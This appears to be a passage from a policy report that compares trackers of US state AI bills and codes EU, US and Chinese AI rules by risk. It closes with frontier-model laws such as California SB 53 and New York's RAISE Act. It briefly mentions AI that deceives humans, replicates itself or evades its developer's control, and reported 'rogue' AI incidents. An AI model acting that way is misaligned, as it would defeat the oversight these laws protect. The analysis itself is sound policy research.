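State legislatures consider far more AI bills than Congress does. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 635 state bills and 107 federal ones in 2024, and 1,208 state bills in 2025. AGORA covers the states only in part, so counts of state bills have to come from other lists. Many people who compile them work for legislators or for companies that must comply with new laws. They usually sort bills by topic, by technology or by who has to act, and rarely by harm.

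By MultiState's count, nearly half of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 are about deepfakes, and two are about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

### What the lists include

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers, has one of the broadest lists, with about 1,000 bills for 2025. A bill can have several topics, and the 17 topic counts in NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) add up to 2,223, an average of about two per bill. A 2024 Kentucky Legislature table that uses NCSL's topic names lists one Florida bill under seven. The bill creates a council on government technology and makes it a crime to possess AI-generated child pornography, but none of its seven topics is about crime or children.

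The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, has a much narrower list. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) looked only for bills that could affect private companies and found 210 in 42 states. They left out changes to criminal statutes and bills on elections, housing and public education. They aim to classify each bill by its primary focus, but some bills still have two or three categories. One bill in 210 would be 0.5%, but their smallest category has 0.4%, so the percentages must be out of a larger total. They fit a total of 239 category entries, which the category counts given here assume.

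MultiState tracks legislation for paying clients and defines AI broadly enough to include self-driving vehicles and face recognition. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the year's 144 new laws into four groups: 67 on deepfakes, 28 that place requirements on private companies that develop or use AI, 22 that bind only public bodies, and 27 with no requirements. The groups add up to 144, so MultiState seems to count each law once.

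The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the think tank American Action Forum sorts federal bills by intent into five categories, and a bill can be in two. Its "Mitigating Harms" category is much looser than AGORA's group of harm tags, despite the similar name. In a 2026 version of the list, six of the first 12 bills are in that category: two on children's use of chatbots, two on copyrighted training data, one on reporting layoffs and one ordering a study of telecoms security. The American Leadership in AI Act is classed under workforce development and research instead, although it would set up a centre to define measures of AI safety and would let victims sue over deepfakes.

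### Between 20 and 159 laws in one year

Counts of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 vary widely. The highest is from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose director reports it in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). PYMNTS reported rough figures from an NCSL official, and the Transparency Coalition counted laws in 27 states.

| Compiler | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 |
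|---|---|---|
| NYU Center on Technology Policy | Not given | 159 |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Transparency Coalition | Not given | 73 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 |

The counts differ partly because of their dates. The NCSL official was probably speaking before the year's last signings. The 20 laws in the bottom row include nine bills that governors had not yet signed, and California's governor later vetoed at least one of them, a bill on children's access to chatbots, according to *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. Most of the difference comes from which laws each count includes. NYU's total would rise from 159 to 196 if it included the 37 laws on data centres, which NYU counts separately.

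California and New York each enacted a law on frontier models that year. Those two laws make up 1.3% of NYU's total and 10% of the total from Gluck and colleagues.

### Shares by topic

The next table compares three of the lists on the subjects that come up most in debates about AI law. Its percentages are shares of the 1,033 bills that Gluck and colleagues found on NCSL's list, of their own 239 category entries, and of MultiState's laws.

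| Topic | NCSL (bills) | Gluck and colleagues (bills) | MultiState (laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and sexual imagery | 45 on child pornography (4%) | No category | 67 (47%) |
| Chatbots | No topic | 9 (4%) | 5 (4%) |
| Discrimination in automated decisions | No topic | 28 on high-risk decisions (12%) | No broad law |
| Privacy | No topic | 4 (2%) | No group |
| Health care | 152 (15%) | 21 (9%) | 9 (7%) |
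| Government use | 251 (24%) | 35 (15%) | 22 (15%) |
| Frontier-model safety | No topic | 7 (3%) | 2 (1%) |

The chatbot and health care figures in the last column come from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which lists 136 laws up to November. Gluck and colleagues also found five chatbot laws, but their list includes the California bill that the governor vetoed, while MultiState's has a New Hampshire law instead.

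A topic's share of bills can depend heavily on whether each bill can have several topics. NCSL put 475 bills, or 46% of its list, under "private sector use", its largest topic. When Gluck and colleagues charted the same list with shares that add up to about 97%, as if nearly every bill had one topic, private-sector use fell to 10.5%. Health care fell only from 15% to 13%. Private-sector use probably fell more because it tends to accompany a more specific topic, and coders who have to choose one topic choose the specific one.

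The figures for deepfakes vary even more. By mid-2025, 301 of the 1,080 bills on MultiState's list (28%) were about deepfakes, according to its *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*. For *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (Public Utility Center, University of Florida, 2026), students sorted NCSL's bills into themes and found only 64 on biometrics and deepfakes combined, or about 6%. The protection of children and labels for AI-generated media were separate themes, and both probably include some deepfake bills. NCSL also kept a separate list of deepfake bills in 2024. If it did so again in 2025, the students may not have seen many of them.

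Privacy looks neglected in the table partly because states often regulate it through general law. Connecticut added rules on automated decisions to its data privacy act in 2025. Gluck and colleagues classed the change under high-risk decisions, so it is not among their four privacy bills.

### Which bills become law

The states' priorities look different if one counts laws instead of bills. By mid-2025, governors had signed 68 of the 301 deepfake bills on MultiState's list, or 23%. (The year-end count is 67, presumably after a correction.) They had signed 13 of 64 bills on state governments' own use of AI and 9 of 83 on health care. Taken together, they had signed at most about 6% of the bills that were not about deepfakes.

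MultiState calls deepfakes an easy target for state lawmakers. Few people defend fake sexual images, and a legislature can often address them by extending an existing criminal law. The bills also put most of the burden on the person who makes or spreads the image, so AI companies have less reason to oppose them.

High-risk decisions, the category that covers most broad bills against algorithmic discrimination, is the second largest in the count by Gluck and colleagues, after government use. But none of the dozen or so broad bills that MultiState followed became law in 2025. Virginia's passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado enacted such a law in 2024, delayed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a version that keeps duties to inform people but drops the requirements on algorithmic discrimination. Texas banned the use of AI to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law, disparate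 impact alone does not prove intent. New York City's audits of hiring tools test for disparate impact.

The totals for introduced bills also contain duplicates, because legislators in New York and several other states often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState merges New York's pairs when it counts laws but not when it counts bills, which makes the share of bills that become law look somewhat lower than it is.

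### Where a law on catastrophic risk would go

NCSL has no topic for catastrophic risk, and none of the Florida group's five leading themes covers it. A bill on the subject would most likely fall under "private sector use" or "responsible use", among hundreds of others.

Gluck and colleagues come closest to counting bills on catastrophic risk, with two relevant categories. "Frontier/Foundation" has seven entries and covers rules for the most capable or general models. "AI Safety" has 13 and covers measures such as safety tests, published safety protocols and whistleblower protections. If no bill counts twice within a category, the two categories contain 13 to 20 bills in total, or 6% to 10% of the 210. The number that address catastrophic risk is probably lower, since a safety test could be for an ordinary product. The frontier bills are a more reliable guide, because Gluck and colleagues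 say they focus on preventing catastrophic risks, such as security failures that injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, shows how the choice of list affects the count. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Gluck and colleagues class it under "Frontier Models" and also under liability and accountability. MultiState groups it with three other laws under broad mandates on developers. One bans several harmful uses of AI in Texas, one stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the damage by itself, and one deals with hidden marks in AI-generated content. A researcher using the first list could find SB 53 by its category. A researcher using MultiState's groups would have to read all four laws, and if they assumed the whole group was about advanced AI, they would count four such laws instead of one.

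Other lists have the same problem. CCIA, which gives no counts, files SB 53 under "Safety Guardrails", a category it defines to include disclosures about a model's biases. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list for five states, places New York's frontier law under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers". American Action Forum's "Mitigating Harms" category could include a federal bill on catastrophic risk, but its total would not show how many such bills there were.

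### State laws in 2026

States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count, down from 121 in the first half of 2025. Fourteen of the 109 (13%) are about companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and at least six restrict health insurers' use of AI. None was a full frontier-model law, although Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. NYU publishes its full-year count in December.

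The chatbot total also depends on the definition. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion bot laws by September. New York and California passed theirs in 2025, and the other ten followed in 2026. Brennen's count of 14 covers an earlier and shorter period but includes "similar laws".

States passed more legislation on frontier-model safety after July. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* report that Illinois enacted a law requiring outside audits from 2028 and that California passed two bills on the organisations that would carry out such audits. Even if all three count as frontier laws, they will probably make up only 2% or 3% of the year's total.

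Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and more than 100 on "surveillance pricing" (setting prices based on data about individual customers). CCIA (2026) found that nearly every state with an active session considered some AI regulation.

### Why the states and Congress differ

Defence and national security dominate the federal counts, but the state lists have no topic for either. The largest topics in the state lists are deepfakes, health care and the government's own use of AI.

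The shares for catastrophic risk are harder to compare. The state trackers mostly record what a bill is mainly about, so a state bill on chatbots could include a paragraph on weapons that no tracker would record. The MIT project's federal figures include any mention of a risk, so they can't be compared directly with the 1% of state laws on frontier models. A direct comparison would require coding the state laws for the same 24 risks.

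The division of powers explains much of the difference in subjects. States don't run armies or conduct foreign policy, so they have little reason to legislate on autonomous weapons or Chinese AI in military systems. They do write most criminal law, license doctors and therapists, regulate insurers and run schools. Outside the defence acts, the subjects Congress addresses are more like those of state legislatures. In mid-2025 MultiState described a law on sexual deepfakes as the only major AI-specific law Congress had enacted, which makes sense only if the many defence provisions don't count.

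Public complaints are a second cause. Gluck and colleagues link the chatbot bills to court cases and to incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. No state enacted a chatbot-specific law in 2024, a few did in 2025, and states had enacted 14 more by July 2026. Parents who have lost a child can testify before a committee, but there are not yet any victims of an engineered pandemic who could testify. Complaints don't always produce laws, however. Discrimination is common among recorded AI incidents, but the broad bills against it failed.

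Visible incidents may also be starting to help frontier-model bills. MultiState connects the rush to set up outside audits in California, New York and Illinois with a researcher's resignation and a series of incidents involving "rogue" AI. These can't fully explain the rush, because Illinois legislators passed their bill in May, before the summer's incidents became public.

Party politics also limits the number of frontier laws. In the first half of 2026, Republican-led states passed eight chatbot laws and Democratic-led states passed six, but so far only Democratic-led states have passed frontier laws.

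The count also makes the gap between deepfakes and frontier models look larger than it is. A state's deepfake law mainly protects people in that state, so all 50 legislatures have a reason to pass one, and the 67 deepfake laws partly duplicate one another. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they may well follow one large state's rules everywhere. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as part of a de facto national standard. The two frontier laws, 1% of the total, could therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

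### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge such laws and raised the possibility of withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects to be left to the states.

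Supporters of federal control use the number of bills as evidence. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, who cited 1,200 bills and complained that states were going in "fifty different directions". The institute replied with MultiState's count of 136 laws up to November 2025, only 26 of which directly regulate AI companies. Both totals can be accurate, but companies have to comply only with laws, so the number of laws is a better measure of their burden.

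Brennen suggests that the pressure may have led fewer states to pass AI laws and moved those laws towards permitted subjects. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted at least one AI law, compared with 39 a year earlier. The legislative calendar could account for four of the ten states in that drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all enacted AI laws in 2025, but they hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

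Brennen also found no simple pattern in which states had not passed AI laws. About 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed them, as had 69% of those under full Democratic control. The states without new laws had more broadband money at stake on average, $921 million compared with $742 million, but that difference would reverse once California enacted a law.

The shift towards child safety had causes other than the order, since the lawsuits over chatbots came before it. The broad discrimination bills were also failing before the order. Virginia's governor had vetoed one, and Colorado had delayed its own for the first time. There was little follow-through on the threats. MultiState wrote in September 2026 that the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines and that no lawsuits had followed, although Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) says the order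 probably contributed to a suit in Colorado.

Federal pressure therefore probably explains less of the mix of state laws than the states' powers and the complaints they receive. It may have discouraged some frontier AI bills, which the administration has consistently opposed, but a count of laws can't show which bills legislators decided not to introduce. After Democratic gains in the November 2026 elections, MultiState expects stronger safety laws in several states. Texas lawmakers have already filed more than 30 AI bills for 2027, including proposals on safety oversight and on reporting rogue AI incidents.

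## Laws of the EU, the United States and China coded clause by clause

Tags on a whole document don't show which of its measures addresses which risk. AGORA's record for the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, a 2024 text from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists ten risk factors and 18 governance strategies. That makes 180 possible pairs, and a reader has to check the text to see which ones it contains.

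Some researchers have therefore read a few laws closely instead of counting many. One team listed 314 risks drawn from company policies and the rules of the EU, the United States and China. Another split part of the EU AI Act into 87 requirements. Both took their categories from the texts they read, whereas the MIT project applied an existing list.

### How AIR 2024 turns a clause into a category

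*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), draws on eight government texts and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The government texts are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation, President Biden's 2023 executive order in the United States, and five Chinese documents on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, research ethics and generative AI. The company policies are mostly terms of use, which list what customers may not do with a model.

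The coders read every line, grouped related passages and gave a single name to risks that different texts worded differently. They avoided language models, which might have invented risks. They then sorted the specific risks into broader groups, which produced four levels:

| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Societal risks |
| 2 | 16 | Economic harm |
| 3 | 45 | Displacing or disempowering workers |
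| 4 | 314 | Encouraging undue worker surveillance |

The Biden order has a sentence against using AI in ways that undermine workers' rights, worsen jobs, encourage undue surveillance or disrupt the labour force. The coders made four level-4 categories from that sentence and found nothing equivalent in the other government texts or in any company policy.

The number of level-4 categories on a subject is a poor measure of how much attention it gets. For discrimination, the coders combined every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race or age, which gave 60 categories. The same method gave 72 for privacy. These two subjects make up 42% of the list largely because of these combinations. Level 3 is a better basis for comparing governments, and Zeng, Klyman and colleagues use it.

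### Which risks each government named

Of the 45 categories at level 3, 23 appear in the EU's texts, 23 in China's and 20 in the American order. The totals are similar, but the texts differ greatly in legal force. The EU figure includes categories found in recitals, the non-binding explanations at the start of a law. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven categories. AGORA tags only operative text, so it would exclude the recitals and could record fewer categories for the same law.

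The figures are also inconsistent. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, counts 11 categories that the AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable, while the original paper counts seven. The original paper gives the American total as 20 in one place and 16 in another. It also reports that all three governments share seven categories, but lists ten. Small differences between the governments' totals are therefore unreliable.

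Which categories appear is more informative than how many:

| Subject | Nearest level-3 category | Governments that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Weapon usage and development | United States, but not all three |
| Loss of control | Autonomous unsafe operation of systems | All three |
| Discrimination | Discriminatory activities, protected characteristics | All three |
| Privacy | Privacy violations, types of sensitive data | All three |
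| Political content | Influencing politics, disrupting social order | China only |

The entry for loss of control is misleading. *AIR-BENCH 2024* describes "autonomous unsafe operation" as covering the use of AI to run dangerous equipment such as nuclear facilities, power grids and air traffic control. That is closer to product safety than to an AI system escaping its operators' control, which has no obvious place in any of the 16 level-2 groups.

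One of the Chinese documents, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), does raise that danger. A clause in it, which also appears in AGORA's copy of the text, tells companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The clause also mentions the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The upper levels of AIR 2024 do not show that China has raised self-replication.

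The choice of company documents probably contributed to this gap. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues wanted prohibitions comparable to those in law, so they left out developers' policies for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release a model. Terms of use restrict what customers do, so they are unlikely to cover loss of control, which is about what an AI system might do when no customer has asked for it.

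Each government also has concerns of its own. Only the EU addresses AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or economic situation, and only the United States addresses the treatment of workers. China's rules address "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Among company policies, only those of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Baidu, include this category.

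### What has happened to the 2024 texts

AIR 2024 records the rules as of mid-2024. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden order, the only American text in the comparison. An updated comparison would need a replacement, and a defence authorisation act would give a very different list of American concerns from a California statute.

The AI Act had not entered into force when the paper appeared. The EU has since amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so some of the seven mandatory categories probably don't bind anyone yet.

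A Chinese national standard based on the *Basic Safety Requirements* took effect in November 2025, replacing that text. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) still lists the deepfake rules as binding, and adds a 2025 measure that requires visible labels and hidden identifiers on AI-generated content. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law, which now directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks (*Boiling the Frog*, 2026).

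### The AI Act as 87 requirements

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, read much less law but in more detail. They asked how many of the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act are about risks specific to AI.

They first split the articles into their smallest numbered parts, and split those again wherever a new "shall", "must" or "may" introduced a separate obligation, which gave 111 candidates. They removed four that only say the other articles apply, seven that give permission, six addressed to bodies such as the European Commission, and seven that only introduce a list, leaving 87 requirements.

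Four raters sorted these requirements into three types: those about an AI-specific risk, a process the company must follow, or a document it must produce. Raters could add a second type where one was not enough, and they stated how confident they were. Confident votes counted for up to three times as much as hesitant ones.

| Article | Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
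| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

The 31% figure is uncertain. The raters agreed least about the AI-risk type, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.61 out of 1. At least one rater saw an AI risk in 44 of the requirements, so counting all of those would have given 51%. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and lawyers might have classified some requirements differently.

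This result matters for the MIT project's measure of depth, which rewards clear procedures. The AI Act has many, but by this count more than two thirds of its high-risk requirements are mainly about organisation and paperwork. Those requirements may still reduce risk. Article 9 obliges companies to identify the known and foreseeable risks of their systems, so the Act can cover a risk it never names, and a coder who looks for named risks would miss this.

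### From requirements to a list of risks

The raters also recorded which risk they thought each requirement was meant to address. Two researchers merged the resulting 107 labels into 40 "risk sources", of which 17 concern data, 13 the interaction between people and AI, and 10 technical failures and attacks.

Unlike document tags, the list links specific duties to specific risks. For example, it links automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, to a specific point in Article 14 on human oversight. It divides discrimination into biased data, biased models and feedback loops that reinforce bias, and privacy into the leakage, misuse and unauthorised viewing of sensitive information. A company can use the list to find which provision to read for each risk.

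The only entry for catastrophic misuse is a general one, "unwanted misuse". The entries closest to loss of control are the lack of a way to intervene and the lack of a way to stop the system. The study did not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the absence of catastrophic risks here does not show that the whole Act omits them.

The entry on stopping an AI system also shows how much the method relies on inference. Under the MIT project's rules, a bare requirement for a stop button would not count as covering misaligned goals. Schnitzer and colleagues infer a risk from the duty, but "no way to stop the system" only restates the requirement in the negative, without identifying why someone might want to stop it. Several other entries, such as "insufficient accuracy" and "lack of robustness", have the same form.

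Schnitzer and colleagues left a systematic comparison of the Act with existing risk lists to later work. They say only that the risk-related requirements do not explicitly address explainability, emergent behaviour or distribution shift (when a system receives data unlike its training data), though existing lists usually include them. The claim about explainability seems inconsistent with their own list, which has an entry for AI output that people cannot interpret.

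Others have started from a list of risks and looked for matching law. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a list of ten broad risks and 70 detailed categories, which the auditing organisation Eticas has mapped to the AI Act. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without saying how to assess them. An auditor therefore needs more detail than the Act provides, even for the risks it names.

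### What a list drawn from laws can't find

A list of risks drawn from laws includes only risks that a lawmaker or regulator wrote about or that a coder inferred from a duty. Using it to check whether those same laws cover the important risks would be circular, because any risk missing from the laws would also be missing from the list.

The MIT project, by contrast, could report a zero for AI welfare in federal documents only because it took the category from published research. A list built from the documents themselves would have had no row for AI welfare. The zero lets readers ask whether the absence is a problem, though it doesn't settle the question.

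AIR 2024 partly avoids this circularity because it combines company policies with government texts. The company policies together name more risks than the government texts, including some that governments had left out. The government texts, in turn, cover workers' rights, which the companies had left out. A risk that appears in neither source would still be missing.

A list of risks from outside the law can reveal what the law leaves out. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, compiled 12 political risks of AI from earlier research, including an AI arms race, then examined the agreed AI Act and found that it excludes systems designed only for military purposes and makes exceptions for open-source models. Sorting the Act's own requirements would not have shown that military AI was missing.

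Outside lists also miss some risks, since they depend on what researchers have thought of. The circularity is harmless when the list is used to help a company comply or to compare one government's rules with another's, but it matters when someone treats the list as a complete account of the risks.

The other drawback of close reading is that it covers very few texts. Eight government documents are too few to show how common a rule is or whether it is spreading. The AI Act study covers eight articles of one law. A single repeal removed all the American evidence from AIR 2024, whereas losing one document would barely change a count of 684.

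### China's rules put political content first

China's 2025 standard for generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups. It also gives reference methods for testing, with a minimum number of test questions and filter keywords for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
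|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | No minimum |

The group on socialist core values includes subverting state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. It has the most keywords and ties with discrimination for the most questions. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that political censorship is central to the standard. A yes-or-no tag would record all five groups the same way. On AGORA's list, the political rules would probably fall under "detrimental content", together with American rules on deepfakes.

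Discrimination is prominent in the standard, but mainly as something a model might write. Nine entries cover content that discriminates by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and other characteristics. New York City's law on hiring tools covers decisions that affect applicants. Both could have the same bias tag, though a rule on what chatbots may write would do little to help a rejected applicant.

Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap between American and Chinese documents on privacy, but this does not mean China has little privacy law. They acknowledge that they may have missed similarities in neighbouring areas of law, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

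None of the 31 risks is about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, although a coder could perhaps place a weapons case under terrorism or national security. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a later draft of the 2024 requirements dropped the reference to chemical and biological weapons. They also describe a Chinese safety test that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", beside gambling and pornography. The Biden order instead called for an assessment of how much AI adds to an attacker's ability to build a weapon. Both cover dangerous chemicals, but a model could pass the Chinese test and still fail the American one.

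Chinese authorities do consider catastrophic risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It proposes keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data, and also discusses the loss of human control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with a Chinese co-lead and many Chinese contributors, makes catastrophic and existential risks one of its five areas, though it does not represent any government's position.

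The framework and the 2025 standard differ in what companies have to do. The framework guides later standards, whereas the 2025 standard supports the registration and testing of AI services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise finds that China's measures focus mainly on harmful content and security rather than on preventing catastrophes. Counting every mention of catastrophic risk would therefore make China look much more active on it than counting only detailed requirements.

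The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The standard's official English title uses "security", but CSET's translation mostly uses "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. AGORA has separate tags for the two, so the translator's choice could influence a coder who works from the English. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the documents in their original languages.

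Even correctly translated texts may not be comparable, because the same safety tag would cover different approaches in the EU, the United States and China. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) analysed which words occur together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. EU texts tie safety to certifying a product. American texts treat AI as a system to optimise, and Chinese texts treat it as infrastructure that the state manages along with social stability.

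### Binding and voluntary rules in other countries

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) directly codes the legal force of rules on the general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. It covers four subjects in 20 jurisdictions: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses, and reporting serious incidents.

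Only the EU has binding, cross-sector AI law on all four subjects. Japan and Kenya have cross-sector texts on all four, but none is binding. Chile and Nigeria have only bills, and South Africa has nothing. A count of documents that mention these subjects could put Japan and Kenya level with the EU, and if it included bills, Chile and Nigeria might be close behind.

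## Laws written for catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois each have a law aimed at catastrophes from the most capable AI models, and the EU's AI Act includes rules with a similar purpose. In an archive of 1,000 documents, these four laws would make up 0.4%. They don't appear in the counts by Hung and colleagues, which cover 684 documents, all federal. Yet they apply to the few companies that build the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

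### How large a catastrophe has to be

Each law has to define the harm and identify the models that could cause it. California, New York and the EU identify these models mainly by how many arithmetic operations were used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. The table also includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

| Law | Harm | Models | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
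|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Over 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Enacted, with agreed amendments |
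| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Large-scale harm in the EU, with no figure | Presumed above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

These definitions set much lower thresholds than the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, which used a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. California's threshold is about 20,000 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for damage. A law on "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense therefore also covers events on the scale of a bad train crash.

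### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

The deaths or damage must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things. It may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. If 60 people died after a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves in separate conversations, the law would probably not treat the deaths as a catastrophe.

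The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model above the threshold and have annual revenues over $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

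The law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them, and the attorney general can sue if the developer breaks its own framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that their disclosures will give lawmakers evidence for later rules. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company could fail to report an incident without facing a civil penalty under this law.

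### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is stricter than California's law in several ways. It bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

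However, this version predates the governor's amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul and the sponsors had negotiated changes that were not yet in the enacted text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), legislators introduced a bill on January 6, 2026 that would largely align the act with California's.

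AGORA correctly marks the act as enacted, but a coder who relies on its copy would read the terms that the governor agreed to change. The ban on risky deployments and the $30 million penalty may not be part of New York's rules today.

### A vetoed bill that still counts

SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53. The text published by the California Legislature would have required developers to have a way to shut their models down, a written safety protocol and yearly outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed obligations on companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers.

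The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In an archive such as AGORA, it would have the same "defunct" label as a bill that never got a hearing.

A count that ignores whether a bill became law would treat SB 1047, which was vetoed, the same as SB 53, which was enacted. Both have detailed measures against weapons, cyberattacks and models that act without human oversight, so both should get the top score on the MIT scale for much the same risks. Researchers studying what the law requires should leave SB 1047 out, but those studying what legislators wanted have good reason to include it, since large majorities voted for it.

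### The EU's systemic-risk rules

The AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk without a threshold for deaths or damage. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

The EU's duty to reduce risk is stronger than anything in SB 53, which requires a developer to apply the safeguards in its own framework. The EU's maximum fine is also much larger, at $300 million for a company with annual revenues of $10 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

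### Newer state laws and the federal bills

By October 2026, three states had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois was the third. California has two auditing laws from 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors.

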